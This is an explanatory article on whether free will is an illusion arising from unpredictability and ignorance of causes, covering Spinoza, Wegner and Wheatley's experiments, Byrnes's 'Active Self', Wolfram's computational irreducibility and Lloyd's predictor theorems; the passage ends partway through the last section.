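# Free will as an illusion of unpredictability and self-ignorance: arguments and objections

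## The view and the ideas it rests on

Free will is the control people believe they have over what they choose and do. For example, a diner hesitates between the fish and the mushroom risotto, remembers that she had fish yesterday, and orders the risotto. While she hesitates, both dishes seem to be real options, and the choice seems to be up to her. Some physicists, computer scientists and philosophers trace this impression to ignorance. They argue that nobody, including the diner, can work out her order before she gives it, and that she cannot see most of what causes it. The illusion view is that the feeling of free choice comes from these two kinds of ignorance and does not show that we are free.

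The feeling of free will has two parts. *Do we have free will?*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, begins with the same scene, in which the diner could apparently order any of several dishes and is apparently in control of which one she chooses. The philosopher Robert Kane makes the same distinction in a passage that Timpe (2018) takes as a starting point in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*: we seem to have alternatives, and the ultimate control of our actions seems to lie in us and not in outside factors. Theories of free will divide along this line, between leeway freedom, the ability to do otherwise than one does, and source freedom, being oneself the origin of one's action.

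A person can have either of these without the other. If a random event in the diner's brain tipped her towards the risotto, and might as easily have tipped her towards the fish, she could have ordered differently, but it is hard to credit her with the order she gave. In an example adapted from John Locke, she stays at the table after the meal because she likes the company, not knowing that someone has locked the door. She could not have left, but staying is her own doing. Timpe notes that most of the recent literature starts from leeway. Others start from the source of the action, and they object that listing what else could have happened does not explain what did happen.

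### Determinism and prediction

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. "The past" has to mean the state of the whole world at some earlier time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses two examples to show why. In the first, light from a star reaches the solar system today, catches a woman's eye and keeps her outdoors a little longer, so the state of the solar system a month ago did not fix what she would do tonight. In the second, a football game on television, a slight thirst and the memory of other Saturdays send Ted to the fridge for a beer. Determinism looks harmless if it involves only these nearby causes, because they look like Ted's reasons for going. It no longer looks harmless if the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, entails that Ted gets the beer.

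Determinism differs from fatalism, the belief that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. In a deterministic world the diner's thinking helps produce her order, and if she had thought differently she might well have ordered differently. But determinism rules out her thinking differently while the earlier state of the world and the laws stayed the same.

Determinism is also different from predictability, though a famous image has linked the two. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could analyse it all. Nothing in the future would be uncertain to it. This intelligence, which later writers call Laplace's demon, is a way of picturing determinism. Predictability concerns what a particular predictor could know in advance with its information, time and computing power, and even a very simple deterministic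 system can be unpredictable in this sense.

A simple rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. If the first number is 0.731648…, the next is 0.31648…, and the one after that is 0.1648…. The first number fixes all the others, with nothing left to chance. Suppose a forecaster measures the first number to six decimal places. Each step uses up one of those digits and makes the error ten times larger. After six steps, an error of one millionth has grown to the full width of the range, and the forecaster knows only that the number lies somewhere between 0 and 1. A measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast by only six steps.

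Mathematicians call this kind of growth sensitivity to starting conditions, and it is the defining feature of chaos. It is one of four reasons a prediction can fail, each of which calls for a different remedy. The simplest is missing information. A waiter who has never met the diner does not know that she had fish yesterday, and would guess better if someone told him. With chaos, the forecaster has nearly all the information, but the error from the small missing part grows until the prediction fails.

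A forecast can also fail because it takes too much computation. Suppose a forecaster has the complete code of a chess program and knows the position on the board. The forecaster has all the information needed, and no error can grow because the program works with exact numbers. But if the program searches for an hour before it moves, and the forecaster has a computer of the same speed and no better method, the forecast will come no sooner than the move. A problem is intractable when someone could solve it in principle, but only with more computing steps than are available. An uncomputable problem is harder still, because no algorithm solves every case of it, however long it runs.

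The remaining reason is real chance. On the standard reading of quantum theory, the present state of a radium atom does not fix when it will decay, and no further information or computing power would make the time predictable.

Of these obstacles, only real chance requires determinism to be false. The state of the world in 1900 could completely determine the diner's order, and every forecaster could still get it wrong. Events can also be predictable without being determined. Nobody can predict when a given radium atom will decay, but we can predict with great confidence that about half of a gram of radium-226 will decay in some 1,600 years. For human beings and other finite predictors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all".

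### Compatibilism and incompatibilism

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. For a compatibilist, whether an action is free depends on how it comes about. The diner orders freely if her order results in the right way from her own preferences and reasoning. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus defended a position of this kind, holding that actions are up to us when they come about through our own choices, even though those choices are determined.

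Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Some incompatibilists conclude that determinism is false and that we are free, a position philosophers call libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine). Others conclude that we are not free.

The best-known argument for incompatibilism is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the state of the world long ago together with the laws of nature. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So our acts are not up to us either.

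Earlier compatibilists answered by analysing the ability to do otherwise as a conditional. On their analysis, "the diner could have ordered the fish" means that she would have ordered it if she had chosen to, which can be true in a deterministic world. But the conditional can also be true of people who plainly lack the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives the case of Luke, whose fear of open spaces is so strong that he cannot choose to go outside. He would go if he chose to, but he is not free to go. Later compatibilists have looked for something stronger, such as a capacity to respond to reasons, and the dispute continues. It matters for the illusion view because inferring "this choice was not free" from "physical causes produced this choice" assumes that compatibilism is false.

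### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the illusion view runs like this:

1. The brain follows physical laws, which either determine what it does or leave some of it to chance.
2. Nobody, the agent included, can compute the agent's choice beforehand.
3. The agent cannot see most of the causes of the choice.
4. So the choice seems open, and seems to be the agent's own making.
5. So the seeming is no evidence of freedom, and free will is an illusion.

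The physicist Seth Lloyd makes the fullest case for the second step in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). He treats anything that takes in a question, processes it and gives out a decision as a kind of computer, and offers a proof that no general method can always predict such decisions faster than they are made. The evidence for the third step is psychological. Experimenters have found that influences people are unaware of can affect their choices, and that people can come to believe they chose to start a movement that someone else induced.

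The second step is defensible if it claims only that no method can predict every decision before it is made. Some choices can be predicted, and Lloyd's mathematics does not imply otherwise. For years Lloyd and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length and then order the same plate of chile rellenos. Until he ordered, he writes, "I felt that anything was possible", but his wife knew all along what he would have. The story also suggests that the feeling depends on the chooser's own ignorance, since his wife's knowledge did not spoil it.

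Being unable to foresee a choice is also different from being unable to see its causes. The chess program could have a complete record of its own code and still be able to learn its move only by searching for it. Lloyd was in the opposite position at lunch. Anyone who had eaten with him often enough could foresee his order, but he may have had little idea why he always wanted the same dish. The two conditions seem to contribute to different parts of the feeling of free will. If I cannot foresee my choice, several options stay open as far as I know, which resembles leeway. Being unable to see what produces the choice means I find no cause of it other than myself, which resembles being its source.

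The move to step 4 explains the feeling of choice. Even if the explanation uses mathematics, it is a psychological claim that evidence could count against. For example, it would be weakened if people felt just as free when they knew perfectly well what they were about to choose. The move to step 5 adds that the feeling is mistaken, and explaining a feeling is not enough to show that. Similarly, a psychologist may explain why two lines of equal length look unequal when one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, but we need a ruler to show that they are equal. To show that the feeling of choice is wrong, one needs an account of what freedom requires and a reason to think that we lack it.

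Lloyd accepts the explanation but leaves open whether free will is an illusion. On Lloyd's account, a compatibilist can regard the results as justifying a central feature of free will, which is that the diner does not know what she will order until she has thought it over, because thinking it over is how she decides. An incompatibilist can take the same results to explain why we have the illusion that nothing fixed our decisions beforehand. Both can accept every theorem and still disagree about whether a free choice must be one that nothing earlier had settled, because the theorems do not address that question.

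The physicist Stephen Hawking reached the same conclusion by a shorter argument. In a passage that Lloyd quotes, Hawking describes operations on awake patients in which electrical stimulation of the brain created a desire to move a hand or a foot. He infers that physical law governs our behaviour and that free will is "just an illusion". His argument goes directly from step 1 to step 5, without appealing to unpredictability or to the agent's ignorance of causes. A compatibilist would immediately ask why a choice that obeys physical law should not be free.

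One can deny free will without appealing to physics. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that people act as they do because of how they are mentally, so they can be responsible for an act only if they are responsible for how they are. That would require them to have chosen to be that way for reasons, to have chosen to be moved by those reasons, and so on without end. If Strawson is right, nobody has free will in this demanding sense, not even a creature that could foresee each of its choices and trace all their causes.

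### Another use of "illusionism"

Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, uses the name Illusionism for a different thesis, that illusion is central to the free will problem and in many ways positive. The illusion is the belief that we have libertarian free will. According to Lenman (2002), in *On the Alleged Shallowness of Compatibilism*, Smilansky thinks this belief is widespread, false because libertarian free will is incoherent, and on the whole good for people to hold. Unlike most philosophers who reject libertarian free will, Smilansky refuses to choose between compatibilism and the denial of freedom. A criminal who had a decent childhood and no desperate need has no excuse in everyday terms, but luck ultimately made him the man he is. On this account, both judgements are partly right, and because they conflict, people are better off with the illusion. *Free Will,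 Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality Of Illusion*, a handbook chapter that sets out the dualism and illusion theses, calls the illusion "morally necessary".

The reasons are as much practical as philosophical. In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, Smilansky (2024) argues that people who expect a complete excuse after any wrongdoing will find it harder to resist temptation beforehand. He also argues that a mother who raised her children through years of poverty would lose her claim to real credit for it. Lenman is unconvinced, because if libertarian free will makes no sense and the deepest kind of justice strictly requires it, then that kind of justice makes no sense either, and it is hard to see what people would be missing.

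None of this affects whether the illusion view is true. Smilansky's thesis is about a belief and its usefulness, and it does not depend on choices being hard to predict. Someone could accept all five steps and want everyone to know about them, hoping that courts would then stop punishing people for the sake of punishment.

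## Feeling free because we cannot see the causes of our actions

The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza gave the classic argument for the third step, that agents cannot see most of the causes of their choices. He held that people think they are free because they are conscious of their actions and ignorant of what determines them. He argues for this in a note to the second proposition of Part 3 of his *Ethics* (1677), where he answers readers who feel sure, from experience, that the mind decides whether they speak or keep quiet.

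Spinoza answers by listing people who feel equally sure that they are free. A baby believes that it freely wants milk, an angry child that he freely wants revenge, and a drunk that he is freely saying things he will regret when he is sober. Onlookers can see that hunger, anger and wine are the causes. The drunk notices only his urge to talk and his talking. Since he feels free while the wine is driving him, a sober speaker's feeling of freedom cannot show that nothing similar is driving her.

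Spinoza then considers a dreamer who seems to decide freely to speak but says nothing. Either the mind makes two kinds of decision, one imaginary and one free, or dreaming and waking decisions arise from the same necessity. Spinoza accepts the second, and says that people who believe they act from a free decision "dream with their eyes open".

In a letter of 1674 to an acquaintance, G. H. Schuller, he asks Schuller to picture a thrown stone that becomes able to think while it is in the air. It knows that it is striving as hard as it can to keep moving, and it knows nothing of the throw. Such a stone would believe that it was completely free, and that it kept moving only because it wanted to. Human freedom, as people boast of it, is the same mistake. (Spinoza has a use for the word "free" all the same. A thing is free, in this letter, if it acts from the necessity of its own nature alone,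 so the stone's trouble is that something else threw it.)

Spinoza's stone mistakenly believes it is free because it is aware of its own striving but not of the throw. Spinoza does not explain why not knowing the cause would produce this belief. Someone who finds a parcel on the doorstep does not know who left it, but she does not conclude that nobody did. Psychologists have tried to explain how people go from seeing no cause for their actions to believing that they themselves are the cause.

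### Inferring that a thought caused an act

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people feel they have willed an act when they interpret their own thought as its cause. They start from David Hume's observation that nobody sees causation itself. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see one movement and then a second, and we infer that the first caused the second. Wegner and Wheatley think we make the same kind of inference about our own actions. A thought about moving comes to mind, the movement follows, and we feel we willed the movement because we infer that the thought caused it.

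Such an inference can be wrong. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, unconscious processes might produce both the thought and the act, whether or not the thought causes the act, and the agent has access only to the thought and the act.

Wegner and Wheatley use the example of a tree to introduce three conditions for the inference. Suppose that on a windless day you think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this kept happening, you would start to feel that you were moving it. You would lose that feeling if the branch moved before you thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if you noticed a lumberjack shaking the tree. So the thought must come before the act and fit it, and there must be no other apparent cause.

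The first condition is that the thought must come shortly before the act, which Wegner and Wheatley estimate to mean within a few seconds, or at most about thirty. Someone who imagines emptying a bowl of soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and does it days later at a dinner party will probably not feel that she willed it.

Failures of the second condition may explain some old mysteries. When a person dangles a weight on a chain, it often seems to start swinging by itself. The hand is moving it, but a push one way sends the weight the other way, and the holder soon loses track of which movement was meant to do what. People have credited the swing to spirits because they found no thought of their own that matched it.

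Wegner and V. A. Fuller tested what happens when people can see another possible cause of their actions. They asked students to rest their fingers under another person's on "yes" and "no" keys and to answer simple questions on that person's behalf by sensing their tiny muscle movements. The other person was working for the experimenters and never heard the questions. The students answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly, so the knowledge must have come from them, yet they gave the other person 37 per cent of the credit.

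In these cases people act without the full feeling of having acted. The illusion view also needs evidence of the converse, that people can feel they are choosing when something else is steering the choice. J. P. Brasil-Neto and colleagues came close to showing this in 1992. They asked volunteers to choose whether to move the left or right index finger while a magnetic pulse stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement. The volunteers tended to move the finger on the side opposite the pulse, especially when they responded quickly, but still believed they were choosing. Wegner and Wheatley call the result suggestive because the researchers did not explain in any detail how they asked about the feeling.

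### The I Spy experiment

Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people feel they had willed an action they had not performed. They seated each of 51 undergraduates opposite an accomplice posing as another volunteer. The two rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse, as on a Ouija board, and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty toys. About every thirty seconds, they heard music through headphones and stopped the cursor. Each then marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

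The students also heard words through the headphones and took them to be a distraction. On four of the trials, the accomplice had secret instructions to steer the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan, and stop there. The student heard the toy's name thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the forced stop, or one second after it. On the other trials, the accomplice let the student decide where to stop.

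On average the students rated the forced stops as 52 per cent intended and the free ones as 56 per cent. Their ratings of the forced stops were higher when the word came one or five seconds beforehand and lower when it came thirty seconds before or one second after, as the theory predicts. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether hearing a word led students to help steer. On free trials the cursor stopped 7.60 centimetres from a toy when the student had just heard it named, and 7.83 centimetres from it when the word referred to something not in the picture. The difference was not significant, so they concluded that the accomplices had made the forced stops alone.

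The rise and fall is based on little data. The accomplice often failed to reach the right toy in time, which left between 27 and 40 usable ratings at each interval, and only eight students gave usable ratings at all four. The pattern was statistically significant (F(1, 47) = 5.00, p < 0.05), but not by a wide margin.

Critics have objected more to the interpretation. The philosopher Myrto Mylopoulos (2015), in *Conscious intention*, points out that an average barely past the midpoint of the scale is weak evidence that people believed they had intended the stops and, if anything, suggests that they were unsure how much they had contributed. Robert Reimer, in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, argues that every stop was a joint action, because both people were pushing the mouse and yielding to each other throughout. The question "how much did you intend it?" could therefore easily mean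 "how much did your hand contribute?" A student who answered that question wrongly would have misjudged how much her hand had pushed, which does not show that she mistook a thought for a cause.

Reimer finds the same confusion in a story that Wegner tells about himself. Wegner was once working the joystick of a gaming machine in a toy shop, believing that he was making a little monkey jump over barrels, until he realised that the screen was showing a demonstration. He was not controlling the monkey, but he was right to feel that he was moving the joystick. Magicians rely on this kind of error when they let a spectator "choose" a card that they have already determined. Pailhès and Kuhn, who study such tricks in *The apparent action causation*, name the illusion that our action caused an outcome separately from Wegner's illusion that a thought caused an action.

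Part of the finding holds despite these objections, because a word heard at the right moment raised the students' answers whatever they took the question to mean. The review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* describes later work in which Wegner and colleagues got a comparable effect without a shared mouse. People reported some control over another person's arm movements when they had first heard words matching those movements. Results are less consistent when the words or images are shown too briefly to notice. Linser and Goschke reported in 2007 that such cues made people overestimate their control over events they could not influence. Later experimenters found an effect only when people had consciously noticed the cue, and in a second experiment they found no reliable effect at all.

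The rival explanation of the feeling is what psychologists call the comparator model. In this model, the brain predicts what a movement will feel and look like, and the movement feels like one's own when the senses confirm the prediction. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review of both approaches, contrasts this with Wegner's general-purpose inference, which relies little on the systems that control movement. The two explanations can be combined. One reason to do so is that inference alone does not easily explain why people perceive the effects of their own movements as weaker than the same effects produced by something else. Another is that, according to the review *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, the same brain circuits seem to be involved in making a movement and in producing the sense that it is one's own.

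That last finding bears on Wegner's boldest claim, that the system that produces the feeling of willing an act is separate from the system that produces the act. Eddy Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, a review of Wegner's book on the subject, calls this "modular epiphenomenalism" and judges the evidence for it inconclusive. The experiments are good evidence that people rely partly on cues to infer whether they caused an action, and that someone who controls the cues can mislead them. They do not show that the inference is usually wrong. Wegner and Wheatley accept that the apparent causes of our actions probably match the real ones some of the time.

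### A self that seems to have no causes

Wegner's theory answers only part of Spinoza's question. It explains why the diner believes that her thought of the risotto caused her to order it. But something must have caused the thought too, and the theory doesn't explain why she is usually unaware of any such cause.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the algorithms of the brain, offers an explanation for this in *The Active Self* (revised 2026), one of a series of online essays about the models people have of their own minds. He begins with how a brain learns to predict what it will perceive. Someone who handles a rock for a while stops being surprised by it. Nobody can predict the individual specks of static on a television screen, but the specks don't matter, so attention soon drifts away from them. A live mouse keeps surprising people in ways that matter, and the best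 a learner can do is to expect always to be a little surprised.

Byrnes argues that people tend to mistake their reactions for properties of the things they are reacting to, so that a joke is funny and a film is scary. In the same way, they come to treat surprisingness as a property of the mouse, a supposed property Byrnes calls "vitalistic force". A complicated clockwork toy may surprise us just as much, but we put that down to our own unfamiliarity with the gears, whereas the mouse seems surprising in itself.

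When we watch someone drink coffee, we cannot predict the exact path of the hand, but we can predict that the coffee will end up in the mouth. When we can predict the result of someone's actions but not the actions themselves, we say that the person wants the result.

Then the child who has learned all this from people and animals turns to its own mind. An appealing idea occurs to it, and plans for bringing the idea about start to arrive. It cannot foresee which plan will come next, though it can foresee roughly where the plans will lead. That is the pattern it has met in the mouse and the coffee drinker, so it makes the same sense of it, and posits something inside that wants things and whose doings are surprising in themselves. Byrnes calls this the Active Self. (Until the revision he called it the homunculus, a word he gave up because its connotations rang false for some readers.)

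Byrnes's account supplies a step missing from Spinoza's argument, from not knowing the causes of our actions to feeling that they have none. Someone who finds a parcel with no sender's name still assumes that somebody sent it. If Byrnes is right, most people don't make the same assumption about their own choices, because their model of the self has no place for causes behind it. This would also explain why talk of brain mechanisms sounds like a threat. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last essay of the series, Byrnes imagines telling someone that she wants food only because her empty stomach has released a hormone that acts on certain neurons. She may feel that the hormone is controlling her like a puppet. If he then tells her that her love of justice depends on other neurons, perhaps a centimetre or two away, she may well be insulted.

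Byrnes thinks that the Active Self corresponds to nothing in the world. He points out that some experienced meditators report no sense of agency, and that some of them still write books and seek tenure. This suggests that a brain can plan and act without this model of itself, but it does not settle whether the model is false. To argue that it is, Byrnes relies on the claim that things are surprising only relative to someone's information and abilities. He does not conclude that we lack free will. He thinks that if physical laws determine a decision, they do so through the person's deliberation, and he leaves it to philosophers to say what free will is.

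Byrnes's evidence consists of everyday examples and reports of unusual states of mind, with no experiments on the feeling of choosing. One of his examples also suggests that unseen causes do not fully explain why we feel free. A man who is trying to give up smoking remembers a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag, empties the bag, takes the cigarette and puts everything back. This takes planning, and its causes are as obscure to him as those of anything else he does, yet he would hardly say he had exercised his free will. Byrnes's explanation is that the man likes the idea of the cigarette but dislikes the idea of himself smoking it, and people credit the Active Self mainly with things they like to think of themselves as doing.

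### Why a simple process can be hard to predict

Byrnes assumes that a brain cannot predict its own next idea. In *The Ammann Hypothesis*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gives a reason why a brain would be bad at predicting the ideas it produces, which he credits to Nora Ammann, who also works on AI safety. When a fox chases a hare that is trying to be hard to predict, the fox needs the larger brain, because predicting a pattern can take much more machinery than producing it. Gietelink Oldenziel calls this difference a generative-predictive gap.

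His example is a source with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it either stays in its current state or moves to the other, and we can set the chance of each at one half. It prints a 1 when it moves from B to A and a 0 otherwise. An observer sees only the printed symbols.

When the observer sees a 1, they know the source is now in A. Suppose *n* zeros follow. The source may have stayed in A the whole time, or it may have moved to B at any one of the *n* steps and stayed there. These *n* + 1 histories are equally likely, and in *n* of them the source is now in B, so the chance that it is in B is *n*/(*n* + 1). From B it prints a 1 half the time, so the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is *n*/(2(*n* + 1)).

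| Zeros since the last 1 | Chance that the source is in B | Chance that the next symbol is a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The last column keeps rising towards one half, so no value repeats. A predictor might also have a fixed number of states, with one prediction for each, and move between them as the symbols come in. With ten states it can make at most ten different predictions, and it needs an eleventh once a run reaches ten zeros. No finite number of states is enough, although the source itself has only two.

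A commenter under the post objected that this was a poor example, because a program that counts the zeros since the last 1 can calculate the exact chance every time. Storing the count takes little memory. Twenty binary digits are enough to reach a million, and the commenter estimated that about 500 would cover any run that known physics allows. Even the ten-state machine does well if it counts to nine and then stays in that state. Its estimate is never off by more than 0.05, and only about one run in a hundred is long enough to cause an error.

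Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he had deliberately compared machines of one type, and that the counter is still bigger than the source, so a gap remains, even if it is finite. For computation in general, the gap can be vast. Another commenter borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, of a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. A line is easy to write by picking two primes and multiplying them, but predicting the rest of the line from the product requires factoring it, which no known practical method can do for very large numbers.

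This answers the objection about size, but a large predictor is not necessarily an uncertain one. The program that counts zeros predicts perfectly only in the sense that it always gives the right odds. After three zeros, it still cannot predict whether a 1 is coming. Its uncertainty comes from the source's hidden state and random moves, and a larger memory would remove neither. The list of primes is the better model for a brain that follows fixed laws. Its writer knew what came next, and a reader is uncertain only because they cannot see how the writer worked it out.

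The diner can therefore be uncertain of her own choice in this way only if whatever in her brain predicts the choice has limited access to whatever makes it, or is too small to model it. So the hypothesis assumes self-ignorance and adds a reason why a little of it could have a large effect. It also concerns the resources of actual brains, whereas other limits on self-prediction would hold however much computing power the predictor had. Nobody has yet measured such a gap between predictor and decider in a person.

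### Ignorance that brings no feeling of choice

Most of the causes we cannot see do not make us feel free. The diner does not know how her body will digest the risotto or why it has started to rain, but she does not feel that either is up to her. The ancient Greeks did not understand lightning, and they attributed it to the will of Zeus rather than to their own.

Sneezes are harder to set aside because they nearly meet Wegner's conditions. The thought "I am going to sneeze" comes just before the sneeze and matches it, and often no other cause is apparent, yet nobody feels that they chose to sneeze. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that people have learned that sneezes usually come without any prior thought. That may be right, but then the explanation relies on knowledge of which movements thoughts can produce, as well as on ignorance of causes.

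Alien hand syndrome, a rare effect of brain damage, raises the same difficulty. Wegner and Wheatley cite a patient whose left hand groped for nearby objects, pulled at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept, so she had to sleep with the arm tied. She could neither foresee these movements nor see what caused them, and she agreed that the hand was hers. If such ignorance were enough to make a movement feel free, these movements should have felt freer than anything else she did, yet she spoke of the hand as though it were someone else.

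She lacked an intention that matched the movements. Spinoza's stone knows that it is striving, Wegner's agent has a thought that fits the act, and Byrnes's agent likes the idea of doing the thing. In each account, some self-knowledge makes the act feel like one's own, and ignorance only hides the other causes.

Ignorance of causes may explain even less of the feeling of freedom than it seems to. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that a man who knows he eats crisps compulsively may feel less free as he finishes a large bag, because he sees a possible cause other than his own decision. But a diner who knows she wants the risotto partly because she had fish yesterday need not feel any less free, because she counts that as her reason for choosing it.

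Spinoza's example of the stone leaves out the sense that we could do otherwise. The stone believes that flying is its own doing, but it is not deciding whether to fly or drop. Similarly, the students in the I Spy experiment rated how much they had intended a stop, but were not asked whether they could have stopped somewhere else. Ignorance of causes might explain why a diner regards her order as her own without explaining why, while she hesitates, the fish seems as open to her as the risotto.

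## Whether a decision can be predicted faster than it is made

The second step of the illusion view is that nobody can compute the diner's choice before she makes it. The strongest support for this step comes from the theory of computation. A forecaster who knew every relevant fact about her brain and every law it follows might still need as many steps as her brain to work out her order. The forecaster would then finish no sooner than she does, like the forecaster with the chess program's code.

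### Wolfram's rule 30

The physicist Stephen Wolfram coined the term "computationally irreducible" for a process whose outcome cannot be reached by any route much shorter than running it step by step. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he accepts that every component of the brain presumably follows definite laws, but he strongly suspects that their overall behaviour is an irreducible computation. He believes that this is "the ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will".

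His examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. His favourite is rule 30, in which each new cell's colour depends on the three cells above it. If the middle or right one is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the left one. If both are white, it copies the left one. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows starting from a single black cell, each centred under the one before, are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001.

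The middle cells of these rows run 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and no one has found a pattern in the sequence as it continues. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) reports that the first billion middle cells include 500,025,038 black ones and 499,974,962 white ones, about what a fair coin would give. He found no regularity in statistical tests, and a neural network he trained to predict the column failed, even though the rule is completely deterministic.

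Rule 150 is slightly simpler and has a shortcut for predicting some of its cells. Under this rule, a new cell is black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. In the column next to the middle one, the *n*th cell is black exactly when *n*, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. One million ends in six zeros in binary, so the millionth cell is white. Working this out requires checking about twenty binary digits, while running the rule for a million steps would take around a trillion cell updates.

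Wolfram suspects that rule 30 has no comparable shortcut, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th cell in its middle column always takes at least about *n* steps of computation. The question was still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page by the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

Wolfram thinks we call a system free mainly because we cannot readily predict it. Someone watching a complicated cellular automaton might well say that it "just decides" what to do, although each cell plainly follows its rule. He says we treat an animal's simple, predictable responses as reflexes and start to imagine freedom once its behaviour becomes complex. He thinks people have wrongly looked for the source of this freedom in fate, the stars and, more recently, quantum randomness, when a simple rule can produce all the complexity by itself. He accepts that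 outside input usually sets off a train of thought, which then runs on for a while and dies out.

*The Phenomenon of Free Will*, a set of historical notes from Wolfram Science, mentions two forerunners of Wolfram's argument. Around 420 AD, Augustine suggested that God might know the whole future while human beings could not. In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek suggested that a brain can explain only systems simpler than itself, and so can never explain its own operation. Wolfram instead locates the obstacle in the process being predicted, so it would stop any predictor, however large, that had to do the work step by step.

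### Defining "no shortcut"

A shortcut might skip the intermediate steps or save work, and the digits of π show that it can do one without the other. Until the 1990s mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute the *n*th digit without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a method that skips the earlier digits, but the work it takes still grows at least in proportion to *n*.

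Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, set out to define irreducibility. They first find that Wolfram's wording is too strict. If irreducibility meant that a program had to compute exactly the same rows as the automaton, then a program that computed slightly altered rows and corrected the last one would count as a shortcut, though nobody would want to call it one.

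They work with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite list of instructions. Any calculation that an ordinary computer can do, a Turing machine can do as well. Let *f*(*n*) be the result after *n* steps, for example the *n*th row of an automaton. The definition then has three parts:

1. An enumerating machine for *f* writes out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on, in order, on its way to *f*(*n*).
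2. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes out other results, *r*(1), *r*(2) and so on. From each of these a second program can recover the matching value of *f* very quickly, in much less time than the best enumerating machine needs, on average, to get from one value to the next.
3. The function *f* is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

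It follows that no machine can compute an irreducible function substantially faster than the best enumerating machine. By definition, any machine that computes the function writes out the results *r*(1), *r*(2) and so on, so we can turn it into an enumerating machine by pausing at each result to recover the matching value of *f*. If the best enumerating machine takes time *T*, each pause takes much less than *T*/*n*, so all *n* pauses together take much less than *T*. Since the machine with pauses must take at least *T*, the original machine must take at least nearly *T*.

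The definition is exact, but Zwirn and Delahaye could not prove that any particular process meets it. They list rules 30 and 110 as candidates, along with the powers of two written in decimal. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, points out that a machine computing powers of three can skip some intermediate values, because squaring 3 to the power 50 gives 3 to the power 100 directly. The same shortcut works for powers of two. Shortcuts are easy to miss, so a process that seems to have none may still have one. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, still described the irreducibility of rule 110 as something to be proved.

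A second reason for caution is that a forecaster rarely wants every detail. Molecules of air move chaotically, but the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses this example to argue that irreducibility only reflects our failure to find the right variables. That claim is too general. Zwirn reports that Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found large-scale regularities in some automata that look irreducible in detail, but that the same approach seems not to work on rule 30. The objection does have force in the diner's case, though. To predict whether she will have the fish, a forecaster does not need to know when each of her neurons will fire, and Wolfram gives no reason to think that her order is as hard to predict as the firing.

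### Lloyd's two theorems

Wolfram's argument depends on the brain being computationally irreducible, which nobody has proved. Lloyd avoids that assumption by proving a result about deciders as a class. He assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a Turing machine can simulate those laws, with random guesses added if physics requires them. Every decider then corresponds to some program. For simplicity, Lloyd considers only yes-or-no questions.

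Each program is a finite text, so we can list all the programs and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can number the questions the same way. Given a question, a decider may output Yes, output No, or run forever without deciding.

Suppose somebody has written a general predictor. Given the numbers of any decider and any question, it always finishes and correctly reports whether the outcome will be Yes, No or no decision. We could then use it to build a reversing program. Given question *k*, this program runs the predictor on decider *k* and question *k*. It outputs No if the prediction is Yes, and Yes if the prediction is No or no decision.

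The reversing program is itself on the list, say at number 57. When given question 57, it runs the predictor on decider 57 and question 57, so the predictor has to predict the reversing program's own answer. If the predictor reports Yes, the program outputs No, and if it reports anything else, the program outputs Yes. The predictor is wrong whatever it reports, so no general predictor can exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument to show that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

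No program can predict every decider in this argument, but each decider is an ordinary program and does nothing a computer could not. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, use almost the same construction, with an agent who falsifies every prediction about herself. They go too far in concluding that a free choice must involve something uncomputable and outside physics.

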